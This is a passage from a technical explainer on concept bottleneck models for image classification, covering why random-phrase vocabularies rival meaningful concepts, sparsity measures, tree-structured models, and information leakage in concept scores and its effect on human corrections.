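The left side follows the order of the explanation, from image to concepts to classes. On the right, CᵀW is a single matrix with d rows and one column per class, so the whole model is a linear classifier on z. The unrestricted baseline is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained directly on z.

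Suppose the best linear probe has the matrix V. The CBM can copy it if some W satisfies CᵀW = V, which means that each column of V has to be a weighted sum of the phrase vectors. If the phrase vectors span the d-dimensional space, this works for every V, for example with

$$W = C\,(C^\top C)^{-1}V$$

Spanning the space takes at least d phrases, and d random directions are almost always enough. The argument never uses what the phrases mean.

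Suppose a probe in two dimensions recognises cats with the weights (3, 1). Let "river bright stone" have the vector (1, 1) and "glowing arc monument" the vector (1, −1). Twice the first vector plus the second is (3, 1), so a CBM with these two phrases recognises cats exactly as well as the probe. It explains the result by the picture's resemblance to "river bright stone", with weight 2, and "glowing arc monument", with weight 1.

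Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, found this effect in practice. They compared attributes that GPT-3 had written for 200 bird species with strings of one to five random English words. With 512 of either, the classifier was equally accurate. Halving the number of random strings did little harm, but with 64 the accuracy fell sharply. Their explanation is that random text vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so 512 of them preserve almost everything in a 512-number image vector. (*Waffling around for Performance* (2023) reports that random words also match GPT-written descriptions when CLIP picks the class without any trained weights. That is a different effect, since the text there still contains the name of the class.)

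Some CBMs learn the concept directions instead of taking them from a text encoder, but their two layers still merge into one if both are linear. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they got over 85% accuracy with "concepts" such as "hboxpfschan", and again with words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. They then added a non-linear step to the part that computes the scores, so that the layers no longer merged. With this change, using irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points, to roughly 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so the model still gets a lot of information about the class through irrelevant concepts.

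### Random phrases on five datasets

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) ran the comparison with fewer concepts than CLIP has dimensions, so the spanning argument doesn't guarantee a perfect copy. They made each random phrase by joining one to five words from a list of about 500,000.

The meaningful phrases came from LaBo, a method introduced in *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022). GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, a second language model splits them into short phrases such as "brown head with white stripes", and a filter removes the class names. An algorithm then selects phrases that each match images of few classes and together cover the varied appearance of each class.

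The table gives Wang and Paschke's accuracies as percentages, averaged over three runs. The datasets show everyday objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), human actions (UCF-101), bird species (CUB-200) and, in small photographs, 200 kinds of thing (TinyImageNet). The last column gives the share of the accuracy gap between random phrases and the linear probe that LaBo's phrases close.

| Dataset | Concepts | Random phrases | LaBo | Linear probe | Gap closed |
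|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.20 | 90.93 | 94.59 | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.50 | 70.98 | 77.53 | 27% |
| UCF-101 | 202 | 79.15 | 84.62 | 95.00 | 35% |
| CUB-200 | 400 | 52.23 | 65.13 | 71.68 | 66% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.78 | 69.86 | 75.25 | 17% |

On CIFAR-10, the model is less than two points more accurate with LaBo's phrases than with random phrases, and the results for random phrases varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. On TinyImageNet, the difference is about one point. An explanation in LaBo's phrases would look far better than one in random phrases, but the model would be nearly as accurate with the random ones.

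It may seem odd that 60 phrases do so well in a space of 512 dimensions. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a bound on how badly k random directions copy a linear function of z. Its squared error, averaged over the choice of directions, is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2$$

for k below d, and zero from d upwards. Here w holds the function's weights and λ_max is the variance of z in its most variable direction. With 60 directions out of 512, the bound is only 12% below its value for no directions at all. But a classifier doesn't need to copy the probe's logits, only to put the right class first, and CLIP already keeps ten kinds of object well apart. In Wang and Paschke's tests, 8 random phrases gave 63% on CIFAR-10, 32 gave 84% and 64 gave 90%. With 512, the accuracy was 92.6%, still two points below the probe. The equation guarantees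 that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

On ImageNet's full 1,000 classes, Wang and Paschke used 1,000 concepts, almost twice the number of embedding dimensions. Accuracy was 72.82% with random phrases, 72.86% with LaBo and 73.03% with the linear probe, and these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The CBM has a million weights and the probe has 512,000, so by this count the CBM is more complex. Both also rely on CLIP, which has roughly 150 million parameters.

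The words matter much more for birds. Many species differ only in details such as throat colour, which random directions often miss. Phrases about heads and wings give directions in which birds do differ. Yan and colleagues saw this even with a cruder vocabulary of random colours followed by "wings". With few phrases, it did better than random words because it was at least about birds, but with hundreds it did worse because the phrases were too alike to preserve much of the image vector. The vocabulary here captures a real regularity. But the names may still not describe what the scores measure, since Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, could identify only about 37% of the birds from the attributes that human annotators had marked in each photograph.

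### Meaning and selection

LaBo's phrases had two advantages over the random ones. They were about the right subject, and an algorithm had used labelled training images to choose them from a much larger pool.

Results from Wang and Paschke's own model, which arranges its concepts in a tree, can be used to estimate how much accuracy comes from using phrases about the right subject and how much comes from selecting the best ones. On CIFAR-10, the model gets 76% with random phrases, 81% with phrases drawn at random from those that a language model wrote for the task, and 92% when an algorithm picks the phrases that best predict the labels. The right subject therefore adds about 5 points and selection adds 11. For birds, the subject adds more than selection, about 10 points compared with 8. These figures come from separate experiments, so the split is approximate. A stricter random-vocabulary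 control would let the same algorithm choose from the 30,000 random phrases that Wang and Paschke had generated, since some of those probably help predict the labels by accident.

Yan and colleagues also found that accuracy depended heavily on how the attributes were selected. They trained 32 directions to separate the bird species, then took the GPT-3 attribute nearest to each. This gave 60% accuracy, against 41% for 32 attributes picked at random from the same pool. When they replaced the pool with attributes written for ImageNet's classes, which are mostly not birds, the accuracy was again 60%. So it made little difference which classes GPT-3 had been describing, as long as the pool was large and the selection used the labels.

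The selected phrases also work on test images, so their directions are useful for telling the classes apart. This differs from overfitting, where one of a million random features can match twenty photographs by chance. But part of the directions' usefulness comes from the labels, and a reader who sees only the final list of 32 phrases will attribute all of it to the words.

### The number of effective concepts

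Since enough concepts make any vocabulary work, Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing CBMs at a fixed number of effective concepts, or NEC:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\#\{\,j : W_{ji} \neq 0\,\}$$

Here L is the number of classes, and the sum counts the concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. If one class uses four concepts and another uses six, the NEC is 5. In Wang and Paschke's experiment on CIFAR-10, LaBo had an NEC of about 58 out of 60, because training without a sparsity penalty sets hardly any weights to zero. A penalty on the weights can lower the NEC.

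With an NEC of 5, no class has nearly enough directions to span the space, and meaningless vocabularies do much worse. Srivastava and colleagues tested a concept layer of random numbers on CLIP's image vectors, and it got 68% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on the birds. Their own model, VLG-CBM, got 89% and 60%. It uses an object detector to mark where each concept appears in the training images, and drops concepts the detector never finds.

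The limit also ensures that the short explanation is complete. Many CBMs use hundreds of concepts and display only the five that contribute most. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, LaBo's answer changed on 81% of images, while the answer from VLG-CBM, which was trained with an NEC of 5, changed on 0.12%. A list of LaBo's top five concepts therefore leaves out most of what determines its decisions, and this omission counts as error in the full cost.

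However, a low NEC doesn't ensure that the concepts' meaning matters. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced CLIP's image encoder with a network already trained on the bird species, the random layer reached 69% accuracy with an NEC of 5, compared with 76% for VLG-CBM and only 54% for Label-free CBM, a popular earlier design. The trained network had already separated the species, so a few directions were enough to identify each one, regardless of what those directions were named.

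NEC also does not account for how many concepts were available. The random layer had 512 directions, and each species could use a different five. Specifying five out of 512 takes 38 bits, so 200 species take about 7,600 bits. The NEC would still be 5 if all the species shared the same five concepts, though that model would be far simpler and, very likely, far less accurate. Srivastava and colleagues tested one such design, which uses every concept for every class. With five concepts in total, it identified under 4% of the birds.

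Limiting the NEC also doesn't ensure that the phrases are true of the image, or even visible in it. With an NEC of 5, LaBo's explanation for one bird consisted mainly of "closely related to the goldfinch" and "often forming flocks with other goldfinches". It helps that five concepts are few enough for a reader to check, but these two can't be checked against a photograph.

### Dividing the concepts among the branches of a tree

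As a remedy, Wang and Paschke split the classification into steps, each using only some of the concepts. They average CLIP's image vectors for each class and repeatedly merge the closest classes into groups. This produces a tree, which they prune to four branching points, or nodes, for the main comparison. A language model names the groups. On CIFAR-10, the first choice is between animals and vehicles, and later ones narrow down the kind of animal.

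Each node has its own concepts and works like a small concept bottleneck model (CBM) that chooses among its branches instead of among all the classes. A softmax turns the node's logits into probabilities. The model computes a class's probability by multiplying the probabilities along the path to it, then applying a learned correction for that class. In one example, the model assigns 99.99% probability to "Sports and Athletic Events" and then 99.91% to "bowling", which gives 99.90% overall.

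The paper gives two propositions about this design. The first is that if the classes are linearly separable in CLIP's space, a flat CBM needs a number of random concepts proportional to d to keep them separable, while a tree with m nodes needs that many at every node, or m times as many in total. The second assumes that each node has a small set of r′ meaningful concepts that separate its branches. Under that assumption, the tree can match a flat CBM's training accuracy, and a prediction that passes through ℓ nodes uses at most ℓr′ concepts. Much of this second result follows directly from assuming that a few concepts are enough at every node.

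To measure how much meaning contributes, they define the semantic improvement over random concepts (SIR) as the relative gain in accuracy from replacing random phrases with meaningful ones:

$$\text{SIR} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{meaningful}} - \text{acc}_{\text{random}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{random}}}$$

On CIFAR-10, the tree gets 91.59% with meaningful concepts and 76.46% with random phrases, so its SIR is 15.13 / 76.46, or about 19.8%. LaBo's is 1.73 / 89.20, or 1.9%. The tree's meaningful concepts are only 0.7 points more accurate than LaBo's, so nearly all of this tenfold difference comes from the tree doing worse with random phrases. The tree is designed to do worse with them, but this means a high SIR can come from weakening the model as well as from improving its concepts.

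The tree's resistance to random phrases also depends on giving each node few of them. When Wang and Paschke gave every node as many random phrases as the whole flat CBM had, the tree and the flat CBM were about equally accurate. The spanning argument applies to each node separately, so a node with 512 random phrases can copy any linear choice between its branches. Even the restricted tree reaches 76% accuracy with random phrases, compared with 10% for guessing.

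Wang and Paschke report an NEC of about 7 for the tree on CIFAR-10, compared with about 57 for flat CBMs. It is unclear how the tree's NEC can be so low, because its four nodes use 60 concepts, an average of 15 each, and a prediction needs every node on its path. The tree's NEC is much higher on harder datasets, at 92 on TinyImageNet and 109 on the birds, where its accuracies are close to LaBo's. When sparsity penalties brought the tree and a flat CBM to an NEC of 5 on CIFAR-10, the tree's accuracy was 90.7% and the flat CBM's was 85.9%. The flat CBM took its concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge, so the tree structure may not explain the whole difference.

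The tree seems to reflect real structure in the classes. When Wang and Paschke grouped the classes at random instead, accuracy fell from 71% to 60% on TinyImageNet and from 66% to 60% on the birds. But the tree is also part of the vocabulary, and NEC doesn't count it or the names of its groups.

### Concepts that are not in the picture

In Wang and Paschke's examples, a flat concept bottleneck model recognises a cat partly by "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". The tree avoids this because it has already ruled out vehicles by the time it reaches the concepts that distinguish animals. But it still activates concepts that are absent from the image. Its explanation for a kingfisher includes "orange streaks", though the bird pictured has none, and its explanation for "bowling" includes "colored cue ball markings", which belong to billiards.

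For a photograph of a weightlifter doing a clean and jerk, the concepts at the first node include "standing musician posture" and "child-sized cleaning tool". Wang and Paschke suspect that the second comes from the word "clean" in the name of the lift. The concepts at the last node, such as "weight plates visible on barbell", are better reasons for the answer, which is correct.

They attribute such errors to CLIP, which compares the whole image with the phrase and doesn't locate the parts the phrase mentions. Yan and colleagues also point out that CLIP's similarity scores are all positive, so a positive score doesn't mean that the concept is present. The cleaning tool scores 0.15, not far below the 0.19 for "weightlifting platform mat", which is in the picture.

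The steps can still help someone find a mistake. When the tree misclassified a parking meter as a reel, it chose the branch for everyday objects over the one for structures and vehicles with only 69% probability, and the phrases behind that choice included "tactical utility belt". A flat CBM adds everything together in one step, which makes it harder to see where the classification went wrong.

### Vocabularies that nobody wrote by hand

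Language models can easily write thousands of concepts, and filters remove the obvious failures. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the filters discard phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too similar to a class name, and near-duplicates. On CIFAR-100, they cut the average number of concepts per class from 26 to 17. That still leaves up to about 1,700 concepts for the 100 classes, over three times the number of random phrases needed to span the 512-dimensional space of Wang and Paschke's version of CLIP.

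Filters like these don't check whether a concept could be visible in a photo. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists some concepts that survived filtering in bird classifiers, including "loud, rasping voice", "a trackpad or mouse" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", which describes diamond. By the spanning argument, such phrases can still raise the classifier's accuracy, so a designer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to remove them. For the same reason, accuracy is a doubtful way to choose between vocabularies. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that general, ready-made concept lists beat language-model-written ones by two to three points with four image models. Writing concepts for the task therefore isn't necessary for accuracy, but the ready-made words may not explain the decisions any better.

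Tapli and colleagues suggest checking the vocabulary before training. For each image, they compute the entropy of the 100 highest concept scores (4.61 if all are equal). On ImageNet's 100 classes, random strings had an entropy of 4.57, Roman law terms 4.50 and relevant concepts 3.66. The relevant words match each image much more selectively than the random ones. The test is less decisive for the birds, where human-chosen attributes scored 4.31 and Roman law terms 4.49.

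Another approach starts from features that the image encoder already has. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) argues that a list written without looking at the encoder may contain concepts that the encoder can't distinguish. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's image vectors. From 20,000 common English words, they named each latent after the word whose CLIP vector was closest to the latent's decoder direction. The names included "turquoise", "fog" and "asleep", and the "asleep" latent responds to sleeping animals of several species. A sparse linear layer on the latents then predicts the class.

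Such a vocabulary is likely to contain distinctions that CLIP makes, which a language model's list may not. But it also lets almost any linear classifier through, because the SAE's training rewards it for reconstructing z. If z is approximately the sum of the latents' directions **d**ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength fᵢ, then for any weights **v**,

$$z\cdot\mathbf{v} \approx \sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{v})$$

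Ignoring a constant, giving each latent the weight **d**ᵢ·**v** approximately copies the linear probe. The sparsity penalty on the final layer limits this copying, much as a low NEC does.

Rao and colleagues name the latents after training the SAE, so the names have no effect on the predictions. Shuffling the names wouldn't change the accuracy, so a random-vocabulary control based on accuracy can't test them. The naming rule also gives every latent a name, however poor the closest match is. Rao and colleagues therefore showed people the images that activated each latent most, and asked whether the images had something in common and whether the name fitted. The latents did better than CLIP's own neurons, but those whose directions were further from their assigned word were less consistent, and some had no recognisable meaning.

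## Concept scores that carry more than the concept's name says

With CLIP, a CBM can be accurate even when its phrases have nothing to do with the pictures. The original CBM, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, connects names to scores more closely. Its concept detector, the network that computes the scores, learns from human labels for each concept. The usual test case is again the 200 bird species, with labels for attributes such as striped bellies and pointed beaks.

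Each concept now has a right answer, so we can measure how often the detector is right. But even a detector that is always right can have leakage, which means that its score for a concept contains information about the class, or about other concepts, that the concept's true value doesn't.

### What a score of 0.83 can carry

If the detector gives a photograph a score of 0.83 for "red wing", readers will naturally take this to mean that the bird probably has a red wing. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but a score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits.

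Suppose also that two species both have red wings and no other concept on the list separates them. The detector could give one species 0.83 and the other 0.91. Both scores count as "yes", so its concept accuracy is perfect, but a final layer with a large weight on "red wing" can use the difference to tell the species apart.

Training can reward a concept detector for giving two red-winged species different "red wing" scores, which help the final layer tell them apart. In the joint method, one of three that Koh and colleagues described, the detector and the final layer learn together to minimise the class error plus a weighted concept error. If each error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, a score of 0.83 for a red wing adds 0.19 to the concept error and a score of 0.91 adds 0.09. An even guess between the two species adds 0.69 to the class error. Lowering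 one species' score by 0.08 therefore raises the concept error slightly and can reduce the class error by much more, so the total can fall unless the concept error has a very large weight.

In the sequential method, the detector learns first, and the final layer then learns from its scores. The detector isn't trained to separate the species, but its scores may still differ between them, and the final layer can use that difference. In the independent method, the final layer learns from the true concept labels instead of the scores, so it never learns to use small differences between scores.

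A CBM that passes the scores on unchanged is a soft CBM. A hard CBM rounds them to yes or no first. Concept embedding models (CEMs) go the other way and give each concept a whole vector. As Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, describes them, a CEM computes a "present" vector and an "absent" vector from the image x and mixes them according to the concept's probability p:

$$\mathbf{e}(x) = p(x)\,\mathbf{e}^{+}(x) + (1-p(x))\,\mathbf{e}^{-}(x)$$

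Even when p is exactly 1, the "present" vector depends on the image and can carry any information that helps predict the class. Park used 112 bird concepts with a 16-number vector for each, so the final layer received 1,792 numbers, although the explanation listed only 112 names.

### Four clusters of points

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which the concept is useless by design. The data are points in a plane, from four round clusters, and each point has one concept label and one class label.

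| Cluster centre | Concept | Class |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The concept is 1 for the upper two clusters and 0 for the lower two. For either concept value, half of the points belong to each class, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the class.

The straight line that best separates the concept values is horizontal, so a simple detector's score depends on a point's height. If the score is the logistic function of the height, the cluster centres score 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, from bottom to top. Rounding turns these into 0, 0, 1 and 1. Without rounding, the four clusters keep distinct scores. Their classes alternate from bottom to top, so a final layer that only checks whether the score is above 0.2 would already get three of the four right.

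Lockhart and colleagues used a small neural network as the detector. To predict the class, they took the majority class of the three training points with the closest scores. Over 20 runs, accuracy averaged 85.6% with soft scores and 49.5% with hard ones.

Lockhart and colleagues also tried a version in which every point has concept value 0, so the detector has nothing to learn. Soft scores gave 98.1% accuracy and hard scores 47.4%. This version imitates an earlier test by Anita Mahinpei and colleagues, who used a concept bottleneck model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Its only concepts were "is a 3" and "is a 4", and the data contained no 3s or 4s. When Lockhart and colleagues repeated that test, soft scores gave 67.3% and hard scores 50.5%. A 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so even a very low score for "is a 4" contains some information about which digit it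 is.

Rounding concept scores also discards justified uncertainty. In another of their datasets, the two clusters for class 0 lie on top of each other, so nobody could tell the concept value of those points. An uncertain concept score is therefore good evidence for class 0. Hard scores can't represent that uncertainty, and accuracy fell to 51.9%, compared with 99.7% for soft scores.

Their remedy is Monte Carlo dropout. They switch off random neurons in the detector, repeat the prediction many times and average the yes-or-no answers. Accuracy was 95.2% on the data with the overlapping clusters but only 49.7% on the original four, so the method kept the uncertainty and removed the leak. Averaging soft scores instead left accuracy on the original clusters at 83.7%, so the scores have to be rounded to yes or no before averaging. The tests were small, though, and an average of many answers is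 still a number between 0 and 1, which could carry extra information in a larger problem.

### Measuring leakage

The mutual information I(A;B) is the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Write C for a concept's true value, Ĉ for its score and Y for the class. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that the score has about the class:

$$I(\hat{C}_i;\, Y) - I(C_i;\, Y)$$

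For the four clusters, the second term is zero. The class has one bit of entropy, and predicting it with 85.6% accuracy requires at least 0.4 bits of information about it, so at least 0.4 bits have leaked.

Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two concepts' scores have about each other:

$$I(\hat{C}_i;\, \hat{C}_j) - I(C_i;\, C_j)$$

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses a slightly different version, which compares one concept's score with the other concept's true value. Birds with black wings often have black tails, so some overlap between concepts is normal, and only overlap beyond that counts as leakage.

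Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the concepts together. They measure what the scores add about the class for somebody who already knows every true concept value:

$$I(Y;\hat{C}\mid C) = H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid \hat{C}, C)$$

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the class. The measure from Makonnen and colleagues can give a different result from concept-task leakage. Suppose the "red wing" score also reveals the beak's colour, and beak colour is on the list. The score has concept-task leakage because its name no longer describes it. But Makonnen and colleagues' measure is zero, because the scores as a whole add no information about the class beyond what the list contains.

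All of these quantities have to be estimated. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then compare the two classifiers' errors. In some of their tests on artificial data, the estimate was negative. The actual amount of information can't be negative, so these results show how noisy the estimates can be.

### Four architectures and a misleading zero

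In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of CBM on pictures of cartoon robots. The models had to classify each robot as a "Glorp" or a "Drent", which the researchers defined by a rule based on body parts. One important feature is whether the feet are pointy or flat.

In one condition, the concept list is limited to what someone would know after seeing only some of the robots. It has a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes in the training data, but the test data contain ten shapes. For the 40% of test robots with new foot shapes, every foot concept is false, and the list can't represent whether their feet are pointy.

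The standard CBM and the CEM work as described above. The ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors. The energy-based CBM (ECBM) learns how well an image, a set of concepts and a class fit together. The leakage figures come from one training run and the accuracies from ten. In the last column, the researchers gave the model the true values of all concepts for the robots where a correction was likely to change the prediction.

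| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Accuracy | Accuracy after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | 74.0% | 84.3% |

Until somebody corrects a concept, the ECBM predicts the class from its encoding of the image, not from the concept scores. An explanation of its first prediction in terms of concepts would therefore describe scores that the prediction didn't use. The ECBM hardly leaks by either measure, but both measures cover only the scores, so they miss information that bypasses them.

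Skirzyński and colleagues also test what information the prediction uses. They "correct" a concept with the answer the model has already given, rounded to yes or no. This leaves the model's yes-or-no answers unchanged, so accuracy shouldn't change if the prediction uses only those answers. The standard CBM's accuracy on the affected robots stayed the same, while the CEM lost 18.0 points, the ProbCBM 17.7 and the ECBM 6.0. So the standard CBM apparently didn't rely on the leakage in its scores. The ECBM still relied on information from elsewhere, even though its scores had almost no leakage.

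### Correcting concepts by hand

People use CBMs largely because they can correct the concepts. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a streak in a skin lesion can set "streaks" to yes and get a new prediction. When the robot models had the right concept list, correction raised the standard CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, above the 88% of an ordinary network.

This benefit depends on who makes the corrections. A simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections. A language model that was also right about 80% of the time overall achieved only 11%, because its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

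With a leaky model, a person's correct answer about a concept can make the prediction worse. Many CBMs pass a concept's logit to the final layer, and the logit for complete certainty is infinite. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes the usual workaround, which sets "yes" to the 95th percentile of the values seen in training and "no" to the 5th. Suppose a person confirms "red wing" for the bird with the score of 0.83, and the score rises to 0.97. The answer was already "yes", but the final layer will now classify the bird as the other species.

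This happens in practice to CBMs that get their concept labels from CLIP. Skirzyński and colleagues tested one of them, the label-free CBM, on 25 bird species. Correcting every concept lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%, while the same correction raised a CBM trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from a single run. On images of skin lesions, correction raised the accuracy of the model trained on doctors' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%, while the label-free model started at 69.7% and fell below that at every number of corrections they tried. The label-free bird model was more accurate with no corrections than the other was with all of them, so someone who only wants the species would choose it even though its concepts are less meaningful.

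### Shuffled labels and revealed answers

Park tested for leakage with a random-vocabulary control, shuffling the concept labels among the training images so that a photograph of a truck might get the concepts of a rabbit. The shuffled labels keep their frequencies and their correlations with one another but are unrelated to the images. If a model relies on the meaning of its concepts to predict the class, its accuracy should then fall to chance.

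On CIFAR-100, where chance accuracy is 1%, a hard concept bottleneck model (CBM) trained on shuffled labels got 1.0%. The label-free CBM, also trained on shuffled labels, got 65.3%, about the same as with the real labels. Its 892 continuous scores preserve most of the information in the image, as they do when the concepts are random phrases.

Park's other test reveals the correct concept values one at a time. With real labels on CIFAR-10, after 50 of the 143 concepts were revealed, the hard CBM's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 89.3%, while the label-free CBM's fell from 86.7% to 77.8%. The "correct" values also come from CLIP and may be wrong about the picture, so the test measures whether the model uses its concepts' yes-or-no values, not whether those values are true.

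CLIP's concept labels can also be poor. The 2025 study *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compared labels from models like CLIP with experts' labels on three datasets. It gave the models the experts' list of concepts, so any difference came from the labelling. The labels could still differ considerably from the experts', and in many cases the concept bottleneck models predicted the right class from poor concepts. Prediction accuracy and concept quality were not strongly correlated.

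The study's leakage measure starts with the concepts least related to the class. It trains one classifier on their true values and another on their scores, then adds the next concept to both and repeats. If the true value of "young" barely helps predict whether a celebrity is male but its score predicts this well, the score must contain other information, such as the name of a basketball team in the background.

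### Imposing a bottleneck

Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage occurs in CBMs because training requires each score to contain information about its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information. In the worst case, one score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the training objective.

Shapes3D is a set of computer-generated scenes, each with one object. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) with only colour and size as its concepts recognised the object's shape 100% of the time. Two variants that predict the class from sampled yes-or-no concept values were right under 30% of the time.

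Their remedy, the minimal CBM, penalizes anything in a score that can't be predicted from the concept's true value. For a yes-or-no concept, this means pulling the score towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and adding random noise to blur small differences. Correcting a concept then means setting its score to one of those two values, which the final layer has received as input throughout training.

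The table gives the percentage of correct class predictions. MPI3D is another set of single-object images where the task is again to recognise the object's shape, and AwA2 contains animal photographs. For CIFAR-10 and the bird and animal datasets, the researchers used only some of the available concepts.

| Dataset | CBM | Light penalty | Medium penalty | Heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 99.9 | 92.7 | 46.0 | 24.9 |
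| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 100.0 | 32.2 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 77.6 | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 88.7 |

Almudévar and colleagues say that the lost accuracy isn't a defect, since it came from information that the concepts don't contain. This is clearly right for the shapes. But the light penalty on Shapes3D removed most of the leaked information that the researchers measured, which was about the colours of the floor and walls, and the model still recognised every shape, so the scores still contained information about shape.

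On CIFAR-10, even the heavy penalty hardly reduced the measured leakage. The share of uncertainty about unlisted concepts that the scores removed fell from 18.5% to 17.6%. In the same experiments, the CBM's error sometimes rose after several corrections, while minimal CBMs with a light or medium penalty benefited most from them. Concept accuracy was nearly the same for every model, so it would not have revealed the leakage or the different effects of corrections.

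Rounding the scores is simpler and often loses little accuracy. In Park's main experiments, the hard CBM was less accurate than the soft one by 0.3 points on birds, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. Park's own model keeps yes-or-no concepts but adds hidden groups of images that tend to share concepts. When a user corrects one concept, the model updates the probabilities of the groups, which in turn changes the other concepts. It was 72.4% accurate on the birds, compared with 67.5% for the soft CBM, and five corrections raised its accuracy to 96.9%.

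Part of that improvement comes from how Koh and colleagues prepared the bird labels, which Park also used. They replaced each photograph's concept labels with the majority labels for its species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels, even for parts of the bird that aren't visible. A "correction" therefore describes the species rather than the photograph, and a few corrections nearly identify the species. The vocabulary also includes the hidden groups, of which the model can have up to 200. They have no names, although one turned out to contain birds that are black all over.

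### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga objects on principle to removing leakage, because concept lists are rarely complete. If the list omits "scales", a model without leakage can't recognise reptiles reliably, however well it detects the other concepts. The missing information is I(Y;X|C), which is what the image X reveals about the class Y beyond the listed concepts C. A CBM needs to get this information from somewhere to be accurate.

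He calls leakage benign if the model keeps the missing information and each concept's own information stays in the part that a correction changes, so that a correction doesn't destroy the rest. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training objective that measures the class error when all the concepts have their true values. This made training a CEM take about 10% longer.

His main example is a CBM for birds with only 22 concept scores, plus 500 unnamed numbers that the final layer can use freely. This model got 73.3%, while a CBM trained by the independent method, with little leakage, got 47.6%. The two detected the concepts about equally well. Correcting concepts helped the leaky model too, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the other model with all 22 concepts corrected. A model with the same design but without the extra training term hardly responded to corrections.

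This refutes the claim that leakage always makes correction useless. Espinosa Zarlenga also questions whether the leaky model is any less interpretable than the other. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models' final layers, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two CBMs that differed only in their random starting weights shared only slightly more, 4.5.

Together, 500 small weights can outweigh five large ones. The 26 points of extra accuracy must come from the unnamed numbers, and a list of the top five concepts leaves those numbers out. In a full measure of the explanation's complexity, they count either as 500 undefined words in the vocabulary or as part of the error term.

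Being correctable is also weaker evidence than it seems. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no bottleneck and no training to detect concepts. During training, he overwrote 22 of its neurons with the true concept values and used the same extra term. Corrections then improved its predictions too, even though those 22 concepts don't explain the whole network.

Predictions that rely on leaked information may also fail on unfamiliar inputs. In the robot experiment, a classifier trained on robots with a new kind of foot could tell from the CEM's foot-shape vectors, with 99% accuracy, whether the foot was pointy. Classifiers trained on the familiar feet were between 30% and 90% accurate on the new ones, depending on the run. The vectors contained the information, but in a form that the model's final layer couldn't have learned to use. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can lead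 to shortcuts and to failures when the data change, but considers these general problems of neural networks.

His argument is strongest when both available explanations are incomplete. With 22 concepts, neither model can fully explain its predictions, and the leaky one is right far more often. But the argument holds only if the reader knows that the explanation is partial. A CBM with separate unnamed numbers makes that easy to report, because its final layer is a sum, so one can calculate how much of a prediction came from named concepts and how much from the rest. A CEM or a soft CBM mixes the two within each concept. Although they object to leakage, Almudévar and colleagues suggest a similar separation as future work, with one extra variable for information that is needed to predict the class but missing from the concepts.

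## A small decision tree whose cut points were chosen beforehand

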